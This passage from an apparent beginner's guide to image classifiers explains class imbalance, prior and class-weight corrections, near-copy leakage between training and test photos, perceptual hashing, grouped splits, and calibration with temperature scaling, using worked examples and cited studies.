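| 800 classes with 20 images each | 96.31 | 95.06 | 94.98 |
| 900 classes with 10 images each | 90.05 to 90.74 | 88.17 to 88.39 | 83.74 to 88.35 |

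The other classes had 1,000 images each. In the middle row, undersampling did almost as well as oversampling while using 20,000 images instead of 216,000. The researchers warn that differences of one or two points could be due to chance, because repeated runs of undersampling differed by more than four points.

They also measured ordinary accuracy, which the pull from the prior does affect. Prior correction improved accuracy, particularly when combined with oversampling. This is surprising because oversampling should already have cancelled the prior before the researchers divided by the original unequal priors. If the two corrections together worked better than one, oversampling had probably removed only part of the pull.

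### Why class weights can stop working

The calculation with the 39 doubtful photos assumed that the model couldn't tell them apart. A large network can often do so by memorising details of each one. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) studied what class weights do in that case.

A one-feature model shows the mechanism. Let every mug have the value −1 and every key the value 1, with equal numbers of each, and let the model compute

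score for key = w × feature + b

A positive score means "key". With no class weights, b is zero and the boundary is at 0, halfway between the classes. If each key counts nine times as much, the loss is lowest when b is about ln 9 ÷ 2, or 1.1. This moves the boundary towards the mugs, to −1.1 ÷ w.

The model already gets every photo right, so it can keep lowering the loss by increasing w, which makes its answers more confident. The boundary is at −0.22 when w is 5 and at −0.022, almost back in the middle, when w is 50. The class weight still changes b by the same amount, but that change moves the boundary less as w grows.

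Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in networks trained to tell cats from dogs. They tried weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the training photos they had no clear relation to the share of test pictures that a network called dogs. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a similar loss of effect.

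Deleting photos of one class, however, made the networks assign more test pictures to the larger class, and class weights failed to correct this. So a network that fits all its training photos can still favour the larger class. The reason seems to be which pictures it has seen, and counting the same few pictures more heavily doesn't help much.

Repeating photos has nearly the same effect on the loss as weighting them, so these results seem to conflict with the success of oversampling in Buda's experiments. A likely reason for the difference is that Buda and colleagues penalised large network weights in all their training. This penalty stops w from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect of class weights. Stopping training early can also preserve the effect.

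A beginner's tool trains only the last layer or two. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this case and found that class weights can still work, but that the ratio of the class sizes is too small a weight when photos are few. For two classes, their formula is

weight = r + (r − 1) × δ ÷ (2π − δ)

where r is the size of the large class divided by the size of the small one, π is the small class's share of the photos, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of photos. They tested it on photos of trucks (91%) and planes (9%), where r is about 10. Almost all the variation in the features lay along two directions, so they counted two features. The formula then gives a weight of about 11 for 90 photos and about 21 for 20 photos. The larger weight gave more even results for the two classes, although with only one or two planes among 20 photos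 the results varied a lot.

If δ reaches 2π, no weight can make the two classes' error rates equal. With 300 photos, 10% in the small class, that happens at 60 features. MobileNet produces roughly a thousand, but many of them may carry little information about the user's objects. The researchers had trained their whole network on trucks and planes beforehand, which probably explains why two directions were enough. A beginner should therefore measure the small class's recall after applying weights to check whether they worked.

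### Whether a better backbone solves it

Buda and colleagues trained every network from scratch, whereas a beginner starts with a backbone that already has useful features. Chen and Su (2026), in *SciLT*, tested how far that helps. They adapted CLIP, the 2021 model that did poorly on Waterbirds as a zero-shot classifier, to three medical collections, with ordinary training and with logit adjustment. The test photos kept the collections' unequal class sizes:

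| Collection | Training | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Ordinary | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| Blood cells | Logit adjustment | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| Skin lesions | Ordinary | 79.9% | 62.2% |
| Skin lesions | Logit adjustment | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| Chest X-rays | Ordinary | 39.7% | 11.1% |
| Chest X-rays | Logit adjustment | 19.7% | 20.8% |

For skin lesions, a small network trained from scratch in the ordinary way had a balanced accuracy of 58.1%. Using the pretrained model added about four points, and logit adjustment added another ten. The chest X-rays were harder, and the pretrained model did slightly worse on them than the one trained from scratch. With ordinary training, it recognised none of the test images in the group of rarest classes. Logit adjustment raised accuracy on that group to 11.3% but cut accuracy on the group of most common classes from 31.9% to 15.6%.

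The adjustment made little difference for the blood cells, which were easy to tell apart. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the prior matters mostly for ambiguous pictures, but the three collections also differ in other ways.

Accuracy also depends on how much of the backbone training changes. *LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared retraining all of CLIP with changing only a small number of its parameters. Both methods used logit adjustment and were tested on many versions of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. Changing few parameters gave higher accuracy on classes with 100 or fewer training images (76.4% against 70.2%) but lower accuracy on larger classes (84.3% against 87.0%). That is encouraging for beginners, whose tools change very little of the backbone and whose classes seldom have more than 100 photos.

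### When the larger class should win

Correcting the prior can make a classifier less accurate. Suppose the classifier will see 900 mugs and 100 keys in use, the same mix as in training, and about 90 of the mugs and 40 of the keys will be too blurred to tell apart. Answering "mug" for all the blurred photos gives 40 mistakes, and answering "key" gives 90. The uncorrected estimate of 31% for the key is therefore accurate, and correcting it would add 50 mistakes per 1,000 photos. The skin-lesion model lost nearly nine points of accuracy in the same way.

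But counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad, and a missed skin cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary check. If missing a key is C times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to answer "key" whenever its share is above 1 ÷ (1 + C). For C = 10, that is about 9%, so the doubtful photo, at 31%, should be labelled "key" even though it is probably a mug. The user can change this threshold without changing the model's accurate percentages.

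Predicting rare classes more often can also produce more false positives. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six training losses on data from single cells. Logit adjustment found more of the rare cell types than ordinary training, but it had the lowest precision on them of the six. A version of class weighting improved both recall and precision, so the trade-off isn't the same for every method.

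A beginner's class sizes rarely reflect how often the objects will appear in use. If the key has 30 photos because the user got bored, its share of the training photos is not a real prior, and the user should correct for the mix expected in use. To do this, the user multiplies each class's predicted probability by its expected share in use, divides by its share in training, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

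This also makes the students' strategy easier to defend. Extra pothos photos can add views missing from the training data, while extra photos of an orchid the model already recognises add little. But the pothos class was about four times the size of the cactus class, which had 7.5% of the photos. If the evidence in an unclear picture favours the cactus by 3 to 1, that imbalance is enough to change the answer to pothos. Team Plants could have kept all its pothos photos and adjusted the model's answers for the class sizes.

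A quick experiment can show why a class is weak. The user cuts every class to the size of the smallest, retrains the model, and tests it on the same new photos as before. If recall for the weak class rises clearly, the unequal sizes were probably making the model assign that class's doubtful photos to other classes. If recall stays low, the class more likely needs photos from new angles and places, or it may look too much like another class.

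## When test photos are near-copies of training photos

Recall for a weak class, like any other score, means little if the test photos are almost identical to the training photos. This can easily happen when a beginner holds down the webcam button, records 200 frames of a mug, and lets the tool set some aside for testing.

The explanation quoted in *Questions about Teachable Machine* doesn't specify how the tool picks the 15% of photos it holds back. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Add Images to a Validation or Training Dataset?* states that the company's own service allocates images at random and doesn't let users assign them by hand. The following calculation assumes that Teachable Machine also picks at random.

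### A tenth of a second away

Of the 200 frames, 170 go into training and 30 into the test. A test frame from inside the burst has no immediate neighbour in training only if the frames on both sides of it are also test frames. The chance of that is

(29 ÷ 199) × (28 ÷ 198) = 0.021

so about 98% of these frames have at least one immediate neighbour in training. At ten frames a second, that neighbour is a tenth of a second away. On average, fewer than one of the 30 test frames has no immediate neighbour in training.

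A program could score well on this test without learning anything about mugs, by storing the training frames and giving each test frame the label of the most similar one. Suppose a user films one mug in ten places, then labels five of the bursts "A" and the other five "B" at random. Each place gives its own cluster of features, and a layer with about a thousand weights per class can separate ten clusters into almost any two sets, so a random split of the frames would give a score close to 100%. On bursts from new places, also labelled at random, the model would be right about half the time, because the labels follow no pattern it could have learned.

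*Splits that Tell the Truth*, a lesson from the vision software company Ultralytics, gives this kind of split as the reason a model scores 95% in validation but 60% in use. Those figures seem to be illustrative rather than measured.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly, to include features that a model has no legitimate reason to use, such as a patient's blood pressure medicine in a model that predicts high blood pressure. By that definition, the worktop behind the mug would also be leakage. The narrower meaning, copies only, is more useful for a beginner because the two problems need different fixes. Moving photos between the training and test sets can fix a test that contains copies, but it won't remove the worktop from the photos.

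### Finding near-copies with 64 bits

Anyone can spot the copies in a single burst by eye, but a large collection needs a program. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, collected 762,129 different image files, mostly from the web, to train classifiers that recognise used data-centre parts such as drives and memory modules. Many of the files show the same photograph, resized or with a reseller's watermark. To find these, the researchers used a *perceptual hash*, a short code that stays nearly the same when a picture changes only slightly. There are several kinds, and one of the simplest works like this:

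1. Shrink the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares, which leaves 64 brightness values.
2. Calculate their average.
3. Write 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others. This gives a code of 64 bits.
4. To compare two pictures, count the positions where their codes differ. This count is the *Hamming distance*.

A small watermark might change one or two squares, and saving the picture at a lower quality might change none. Lobandi and colleagues treat two images as near-copies if at most 6 of the 64 bits differ. Two codes made by tossing coins would be that close about once in 220 billion comparisons.

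Most product shots have something dark in the middle of a white background, so their codes are more alike than random codes would be, even when the products differ. In an earlier version of the method, Lobandi and colleagues grouped images through chains of matches. If A matched B and B matched C, all three went into one group, although A and C could differ in 12 bits. One such group grew to 76,558 product shots.

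Under the final rule, the program picks an image as the centre of a group, adds every ungrouped image within 6 bits of it, then picks a new centre from the images that are left. This avoids chains and so prevents giant groups, but it can separate two close images. If one is 6 bits from a centre and the other is 7, only the first joins that group, even if the two differ by a single bit.

The *leakage rate* measures how many test images have a copy in training:

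leakage rate = test images with a group member in training ÷ all test images

The rate was 0.75 for a random split of single images and is 0 by definition for a grouped split, although a few close pairs from different groups may still have one photo in the training set and the other in the test set.

Beginners who download photos may also get copies. Lobandi and colleagues checked nine public collections of electronic waste photos and found that 42% of the 87,830 images were exact or altered copies of others in the same collection. The largest collection had 29,120 files but only 3,640 distinct photos, or one for every eight files. If each photo has eight versions, a random split will almost always put versions of the same photo in both the training and test sets. Setting the test photos aside before making any copies prevents this, as it does with oversampling.

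Testing on a second collection doesn't always avoid this problem either. Almost half of the distinct images had a near-copy in another of the nine collections, mostly because three of the collections were versions or re-uploads of one another.

### What copies added to the score

Lobandi and colleagues first trained a model without 10,955 near-copies of test images, then put them back and trained it again. This raised the leakage rate from 0 to 0.37. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points when scored against labels from people, but by 3.0 points when scored against labels from Qwen3.5, an AI model that had also labelled the training images.

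Near-copies of a photo tend to get the same label, even when that label is wrong. If Qwen3.5 labels a photo of a network card as a storage card, it will probably make the same mistake on a watermarked copy. A classifier that memorises the training copy then repeats the mistake on the test copy, and its answer counts as wrong against the human label but right against Qwen3.5's label.

Copies can still inflate the score when people label the test. Here, Qwen3.5's labels agreed with the human ones on only 66% of the test images, and the classifier already scored 64.3% without the copies, so even perfect memory of those training labels could hardly have raised its score. In a beginner's dataset, every frame of the mug has the correct label "mug" in both sets, so a memorised frame always counts as correct. The beginner's case is therefore closer to the one with the 3.0-point gain.

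The gain for a webcam burst could well be larger, because nearly all of its test frames have a copy in training. If the gain grew in proportion to the leakage rate, it would be about 6 points at a rate of 0.75, but Lobandi and colleagues measured the gain only at 0.37, with one training run.

### Copies or fewer photos

Removing copies also makes the training set smaller, which can lower accuracy by itself. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, designed experiments to separate the effect of removing copies from the effect of having less training data. They studied a method some researchers use to classify malicious programs, which is to draw each program file as an image, usually with one grey pixel per byte, and train an image classifier on the results. Programs in the same family share code, so many of the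 images are nearly identical.

Larson and Leach trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on seven collections, first with a random split and then with one image per group of near-copies and no group on both sides. They also took the models from the random split and compared their accuracy on leaked test images, which had a near-copy in training, with their accuracy on clean ones:

| Collection | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, no copies | Leaked minus clean, in points |
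|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 99.6% | 99.1% | 5.6 (may be chance) |
| Dumpware10 | 98.0% | 96.7% | 2.8 (may be chance) |
| AndroDex | 96.3% | 92.7% | 4.8 |
| Virus-MNIST | 92.3% | 87.1% | 14.4 |
| MaleVis | 96.4% | 90.3% | 20.4 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 78.7% | 70.3% | 20.8 |
| MOTIF | 63.4% | 52.9% | 32.9 |

The drops for Malimg and Dumpware10 may also be due to chance. The last column compares two sets of test images under one model, so training set size cannot explain the difference. Leaked images might come mostly from easy classes, so Larson and Leach adjusted the clean images to the same mix of classes.

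That adjustment probably doesn't remove the whole problem, because images with many copies may be easier than others in the same class. In the E-Waste-Bench results, a model trained without the near-copies got 67.3% right on the test photos that had them and 62.6% on the rest, a gap of almost five points without any leakage. Gaps of 20 or 30 points are too large to explain by difficulty alone, but part of them may have nothing to do with memory.

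To test the effect of training-set size, Larson and Leach kept the test images from the split without copies and removed every near-copy of them from the training pool. They then trained on different selections from that pool, some with one image per group and some with extra copies of the training images. The sets with extra copies never did significantly better than sets of the same size with one image per group. Training on the whole pool, which had 1.2 to 2.3 times as many images, gave about the same accuracy as training on one image per group. On MaleVis, the whole pool gave 90.6% accuracy, far below the 96.4% from the random split. Since adding images did not close this gap, the random split's higher accuracy must have come from near-copies shared between its training and test sets.

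A high leakage rate doesn't always mean a badly inflated score. In random splits of the Malimg dataset, about a third of the test images had a near-copy in training, yet removing the copies lowered the score by only half a point. The copies made little difference because the classes were so easy to tell apart.

The percentages don't carry over to ordinary photographs. Larson and Leach cite earlier work that found near-copies in the training set for 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's. In MaleVis's published split, the figure was 50.6%. A webcam burst split at random is closer to MaleVis than to CIFAR, and its share of near-copies is probably even higher.

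Larson and Leach adjusted whole networks, whereas a beginner's tool trains only the last layer or two. That difference may not protect the beginner much. On the five collections where accuracy clearly fell, a program that gave each image the label of its closest match in training lost between 16.8 and 33.8 points, more than the networks did. A small classifier on a fixed backbone also depends on how similar an image is to the training images, though nobody in these studies measured how much near-copies raise its accuracy.

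### What a hash misses

Checking for identical files catches even fewer copies than a perceptual hash does. MalNet-Tiny contains no repeated program files, but 14.9% of its test images match a training image pixel for pixel, because different files can contain the same code. Saving a photo again can also change the file without visibly changing the picture.

A perceptual hash detects the saved copy, but not the same mug turned by 90 degrees or moved to the other side of the frame. The code changes because different squares are now bright, even though the mug, the table and the light are the same. Web pages that sell one item often show it from several sides, and Lobandi and colleagues removed every training image that came from the same page as a test image. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points. It would be expected to fall if such images leak, but a difference this small could be chance.

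Another method is to compare photos by the features a pretrained network extracts from them. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) tested this on 5,000 photos, making altered copies with flips, rotations, crops, blur and colour changes. With a threshold strict enough that almost no unrelated photos would match, the method found all the unaltered copies but only 16% of the altered ones. A collection may therefore contain many near-copies even if a detector finds few.

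Beginners who take their own photos don't need a near-duplicate detector, because they know where and when they took each picture and can record it in a folder name such as "kitchen, Tuesday".

### Splitting by session

With those folder names, a user can make a grouped split by hand, grouping by session where Mohanty and colleagues grouped by leaf. Suppose they photograph the mug, the spoon and the key in ten places, taking ten photos of each object in each place. They keep all 60 photos from two of the places for the test and train on the other 240. If the tool makes its own split, they upload only the 240 and test the finished model on the 60. They can still use the tool's own score to spot that training has gone wrong, but it is a poor measure of how well the model will work in a new room.

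The result depends on which two places the user chose. They can check this by repeating the procedure five times with a different pair each time, so that every photo is tested once. Suppose the five scores are 95%, 93%, 96%, 60% and 94%. The average is about 88%, but the user learns more from the 60% score, which means the model fails in one pair of places. A random split would have put photos from both those places in training and hidden the failure.

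Ultralytics advises splitting photos by whatever will be new when people use the model. If people will photograph the same mug in new rooms, the test needs new rooms. If they will photograph new mugs, the test needs mugs that are not in training, which holding back rooms won't provide. If both will be new, the test should use a new mug in a new room, and photos of that mug in the old rooms should stay out of training.

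Some sets of photos cannot be split into fair training and test sets. Suppose the user photographed the mug only in the kitchen on Monday and the key only in the office on Tuesday. Putting all of Monday's photos in the test set leaves no mugs to train on, and dividing them puts near-copies in both sets. Training on the first 170 frames of a burst and testing on the last 30 leaves only one test frame with an immediate neighbour in training, but the table, light and camera position are still the same. No split of these photos can show whether the model recognises mugs or kitchens, so the user has to take more photos.

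A second session for each class makes a grouped split possible, but its location matters. If both mug sessions are in kitchens and both key sessions are in offices, a model that recognises kitchens can pass the grouped test. If the user photographs each object in both a kitchen and an office, they can train the model on photos from one room and test it on photos from the other, then swap.

### Pictures the backbone has already seen

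The backbone was trained on a large collection of pictures, which could include test pictures from the web or a public dataset, even ones the user downloaded to get an independent test. A photo the user took today can't be in that collection because the backbone was already trained.

Ramos and colleagues searched LAION, a set of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, for test images from well-known collections. They found identical or nearly identical matches for 10.67% of the test images in OpenImages and 1.81% of the photos in Flickr30k. They also tested a CLIP model trained on LAION as a zero-shot classifier on ImageNet. It was right on 67.7% of the 2,281 images with near-identical matches in LAION and 54.8% of an equally large random sample.

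The overall score changed much less, because few images had a match. Accuracy was 54.2% on the whole test and 53.5% without the near-identical images. Ramos and colleagues note that developers who check their own models for overlap often conclude that it matters little, and this result is compatible with that conclusion for the overall score. But a user who downloads 20 popular pictures of mugs may by chance pick mostly images that the backbone has seen. As with the hardware photos, pictures that appear many times on the web may also be easier to recognise.

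Copies can even lower a score. Ramos and colleagues found 789 images in ImageNet's validation set that were identical to training images, and 778 of them had a different label in each set. A ResNet-50 was 80.4% accurate overall but only 29.2% accurate on those 778. The researchers conclude that the network had memorised the training labels. That is plausible, but a picture that two people label differently is probably ambiguous, so a network never trained on it would often disagree with the validation label too. Counting how often the network gave the training label instead would help determine whether it had memorised those labels.

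These experiments tested whole models. A beginner's small classifier learns its classes from the user's photos, so the pretrained backbone cannot have memorised the user's labels. The backbone may still produce clearer features for pictures from its own training data, but Ramos and colleagues did not measure this. Training the backbone on photos of other mugs does not raise the same problem, because a pretrained backbone is useful for what it has learned about objects in general.

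### When copies belong in the test

Near-copies sometimes do no harm if the classifier will work in the same conditions where the user trained it. Resellers reuse each other's catalogue photos, so a program that sorts their listings will keep receiving near-copies of its training photos. If three quarters of the incoming photos have a near-copy in training, a test with a leakage rate of 0.75 may predict the program's accuracy better than a test with no copies. Reporting accuracy separately for photos with and without a copy would be better still, because the share of copies can change.

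The webcam test is harder to defend this way. Even if the mug never leaves the table, the classifier will be used on frames taken the next day, after someone has moved the lamp or nudged the camera, rather than a tenth of a second before or after a training frame.

To test the effect of time, Larson and Leach trained on MOTIF malware that had appeared by January 2020 and tested on malware from the following 16 months. Accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 45.4% for random splits with the same number of images per family. The later malware had far fewer near-copies in the training set, but the programs had also changed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. A mug changes much less than malware does, so the drop should be smaller for a beginner's classifier.

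A test without near-copies can still differ from real use. With the grouped split, Lobandi and colleagues' model got 84.7% right on product-catalogue photos but only 42.1% on photos from marketplaces and auctions, which are the closest in the collection to hardware leaving service. If a classifier will stay at one table, the user can take the test photos there on another day, after putting the camera away and setting it up again.

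## Why the wrong answer comes with a high percentage

A user who sets the camera up again the next day may see the classifier label the key a mug with 99% confidence. Most people would read that as the chance the answer is right. For *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues watched 14 children aged 7 to 13 work out for themselves what the percentages meant. In two sessions, in 2018 and 2019, the children trained version 1.0 of Teachable Machine on folded-paper shapes, then swapped classifiers with a partner and tried to confuse each other's. The screen showed a live percentage for each class.

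The children took a steady 100% as success if the class was correct and as a mistake if it was wrong. If the percentages jumped between classes, they thought the classifier was confused. Three of them kept training until they saw 100%. One of the three, called Sandy in the study, noticed a lower figure on a correct answer and asked, "It's not 100%, should I do this again then?" Some children reached 100% by making the task easier, either using objects that looked less alike or zooming in until no background was left. A boy called John covered the whole camera with coloured stickers. His classifier then worked for other people too, but it recognised colours instead of paper shapes.

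The live scores also helped the children find out what their models were using. Sandy and an adult took a scarf and a pair of glasses on and off and watched the percentages change. Sandy concluded that the classifier was "focusing on the glasses and the scarf." Dwivedi and colleagues recommend showing children the scores because the scores prompted this kind of experiment. The study had no group without scores, and adults asked guiding questions throughout, so we can't tell from it how much the scores helped. The advice is still sensible because, although a steady 100% is weak evidence that the answer is right, a drop when the scarf comes off suggests that the model was using the scarf.

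### Training keeps rewarding larger scores

In a model with two classes, confidence depends only on the *margin*, which is the winning score minus the other score:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−margin))

| Margin | Confidence | Loss if the answer is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 8.0003 |

Suppose the model classifies every training photo correctly with a margin of 2. Doubling all its weights and constants doubles every margin to 4. The model's answers stay the same, but the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018, and doubling again brings it close to zero. Training therefore keeps enlarging the weights after the model has stopped making mistakes on the training photos, as it did in the class-weight example. A beginner's last layer will often classify every training photo correctly early in training.

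The model's margins are also larger on new photos, but its accuracy may no longer be perfect. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 new photos right and has the same margin on all of them. With a margin of 2, its confidence is 88.1%, close to its actual accuracy of 90%. With a margin of 8, its confidence rises to 99.97% while its accuracy stays at 90%. A user who looks only at accuracy would miss this difference, but the average loss on the new photos rises from 0.33 to 0.80 because each of the ten mistakes now has a loss of about 8.

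*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the loss on test images got worse while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping early to keep the percentages accurate would therefore have meant more wrong answers. A stronger penalty on large weights made the percentages more accurate, and they kept improving past the strength that gave the fewest wrong answers. Both results fit this explanation, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have proved the cause.

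### Further along a learned direction

A model can also be too confident about a picture unlike any it trained on. Suppose its only feature is redness, which is 1 for every photo of a red mug and −1 for every photo of a silver key, and the margin is twice the redness. A red mug then gets 88.1% for "mug". A fire extinguisher that fills the frame might have a redness of 4, which gives a margin of 8 and 99.97% for "mug". The extinguisher gets a higher percentage than any mug in the training set because the formula just multiplies redness by a weight, even when the redness is far outside the range of the training photos.

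Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks behaves like this. A ReLU is a step in a network that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score follows a linear formula, like the one in the redness example.

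In the proof, an input moves away from zero in a straight line as all its numbers are multiplied by a growing factor. The line can't return to a region it has left, because the regions have no dents or holes. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-rising score and the others keeps growing, so that class's softmax share approaches 100%.

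The theorem requires the network's scores to be linear within each region, as they are with ReLU, some of its variants and the usual ways of pooling features. It also requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, which a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate. The result then holds for almost every direction, but only if inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are limited to the range from black to white, so Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images.

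Researchers multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident. The typical factor was 8.1, which produced pixel values that no photo can have. But when they forced the values back into the valid range, the network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the images. Limiting pixels to valid values therefore does not prevent high confidence on meaningless images, although a user is unlikely to encounter such images by accident.

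Hein and colleagues also proved that a network can avoid this problem if it scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples and each example's influence fades with distance. Far from the training data, such a network gives every class nearly the same percentage.

### An object from no class

A photo of a shoe is a more likely problem than amplified noise. The classifier must still call it a mug, a spoon or a key, and the shares are roughly equal only if the three scores are close. Training does nothing to bring the scores for a shoe together, because the training photos include no shoes. Close scores also become rarer as the weights grow. If the "mug" score for a shoe leads by 2 early in training and the weights then grow fourfold, it will lead by 8, even though the model has received no new evidence about shoes.

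Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles, and tested it on pictures from other collections. Its average confidence was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on photos of house numbers and 73.8% on photos of classrooms. The lower averages show that confidence partly reflects whether an object is familiar. But 80% is still high for a house number, because every label the network can choose, such as truck or frog, is wrong.

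### Measuring the gap

A model has good *calibration* if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given at 80% are correct. The usual measure of the disagreement is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To calculate it, a user sorts the test photos into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over the bins of (photos in the bin ÷ all photos) × |accuracy − average confidence|

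The vertical bars mean that the size of the gap counts and its direction doesn't. Here is an invented example with 100 photos:

| Confidence | Photos | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 60 | 99% | 54 | 90% | 9 points | 5.4 |
| 70% to 95% | 30 | 85% | 21 | 70% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| Below 70% | 10 | 55% | 6 | 60% | 5 points | 0.5 |

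The ECE is 5.4 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 10.4 points. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and slightly underconfident in the third.

ECE is unreliable on small tests. Teachable Machine holds back 45 of 300 photos for testing. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 15 of those photos 95% confidence, another 15 80% and the last 15 60%, its measured ECE would still average about 7.5 points by chance alone. A low ECE also doesn't mean a model is useful. With three equally common classes, a program that ignores the picture and always answers "mug, 33%" is perfectly calibrated.

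### One number to cool the scores

Guo and colleagues calculated the ECE of networks that were new at the time. The 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, while a much older and less accurate design had 4.85%. A network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to recognise 200 bird species had 9.19%.

The recommended repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides every score by one number, the temperature T, before softmax turns the scores into percentages. A T above 1 brings the percentages closer together, while a T below 1 spreads them apart. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy can't change. To find T, the user tries different values on labelled photos that the model didn't train on and keeps the one with the lowest loss. For the model with a margin of 8 and an accuracy of 90%, the best T is about 3.6, which reduces the margin to 2.2 and the confidence to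 90%.

This lowered the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100 and from 9.19% to 1.85% on the birds. More complicated methods usually did no better on images. The networks had evidently learned scores that were too large by roughly the same factor everywhere, as we would expect from the margin calculation.

A beginner who sees only percentages can still do this with a calculator by raising each share to the power 1 ÷ T and rescaling the results to total 100%, which is equivalent to dividing the scores by T. For T = 2, that means taking square roots. In the mug photo from the start, with shares of 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%, this lowers the mug's share to about 89%. Like prior correction, this fails if the screen has rounded the small shares to zero.

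### What newer backbones changed

The 2017 results no longer describe all networks. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer ImageNet models were underconfident on ordinary test images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4 points because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling cut that to 1.6.

Hekler and colleagues then retrained ConvNeXt and other pretrained models for medical tasks, first training only a new last layer and later adjusting the whole network. The datasets ranged from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 eye scans. On the skin-lesion dataset, they also tested the models on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images. Calibration error rose along with the number of mistakes, as it had in older networks, even though the newer models had avoided this on ImageNet. They attribute the models'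 robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on vast numbers of similar images rather than to the models' design. A beginner's photos may resemble ImageNet more than skin lesions do, so a mug classifier could lose less of that robustness.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable picture of pretraining in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and changed images. Correcting the pretrained models' percentages still improved their calibration significantly, so pretraining reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

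More training data may not remove the overconfidence either. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested a small pretrained text classifier after further training on different amounts of data. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points with 5% of the data and by 6.6 points with all of it. The differences between sizes were no larger than those between repeated runs, so the result suggests only that overconfidence doesn't reliably shrink with more data. The smallest set left only 14 examples for fitting the temperatures, about as many as a beginner might have to spare.

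### A correction fitted in the wrong room

A temperature chosen using one set of photos can give the wrong percentage on another. Suppose a model has a margin of 8 on every photo and gets 97% right on held-back photos from the training sessions. The best temperature, T, is then 2.3, which makes the model report 97%. In a new room, it gets only 70% right but still reports 97%, because the margins and T are the same. Reporting 70% there would take a T of about 9.4, which the user could find only by labelling photos from that room.

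Near-copies in the held-back set can make the correction harmful. If the model gets all 45 held-back frames right, its confidence looks too low, and the loss on those frames keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero. A program searching for the best temperature will therefore push every confidence towards 100%.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well corrections survive a change in the images. They fitted temperatures on ordinary photos, then applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The table gives the ECE in points for the middle of the 80 distorted sets and for the set three quarters of the way towards the worst:

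| Method | CIFAR-10, middle | CIFAR-10, three quarters | ImageNet, middle | ImageNet, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, uncorrected | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ten networks, averaged | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling still helped in these tests, but the remaining error grew quickly as the distortion increased, and a user who had checked only ordinary photos would not have known. In a separate test on ad-click data, temperature scaling made the percentages worse.

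Recent results are similar or worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures on clear satellite images and tested them on cloudy ones. At a medium level of cloud, the ECE of one group of models was 40.0 points before the correction and 40.3 after it. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling added 1.8 and 3.4 points of error for EVA, a newer ImageNet model, at the two strongest levels of distortion. EVA's confidence had been too low on ordinary photos, so the correction raised it. Distortion also raises confidence relative to accuracy, and the original low confidence had been offsetting that.

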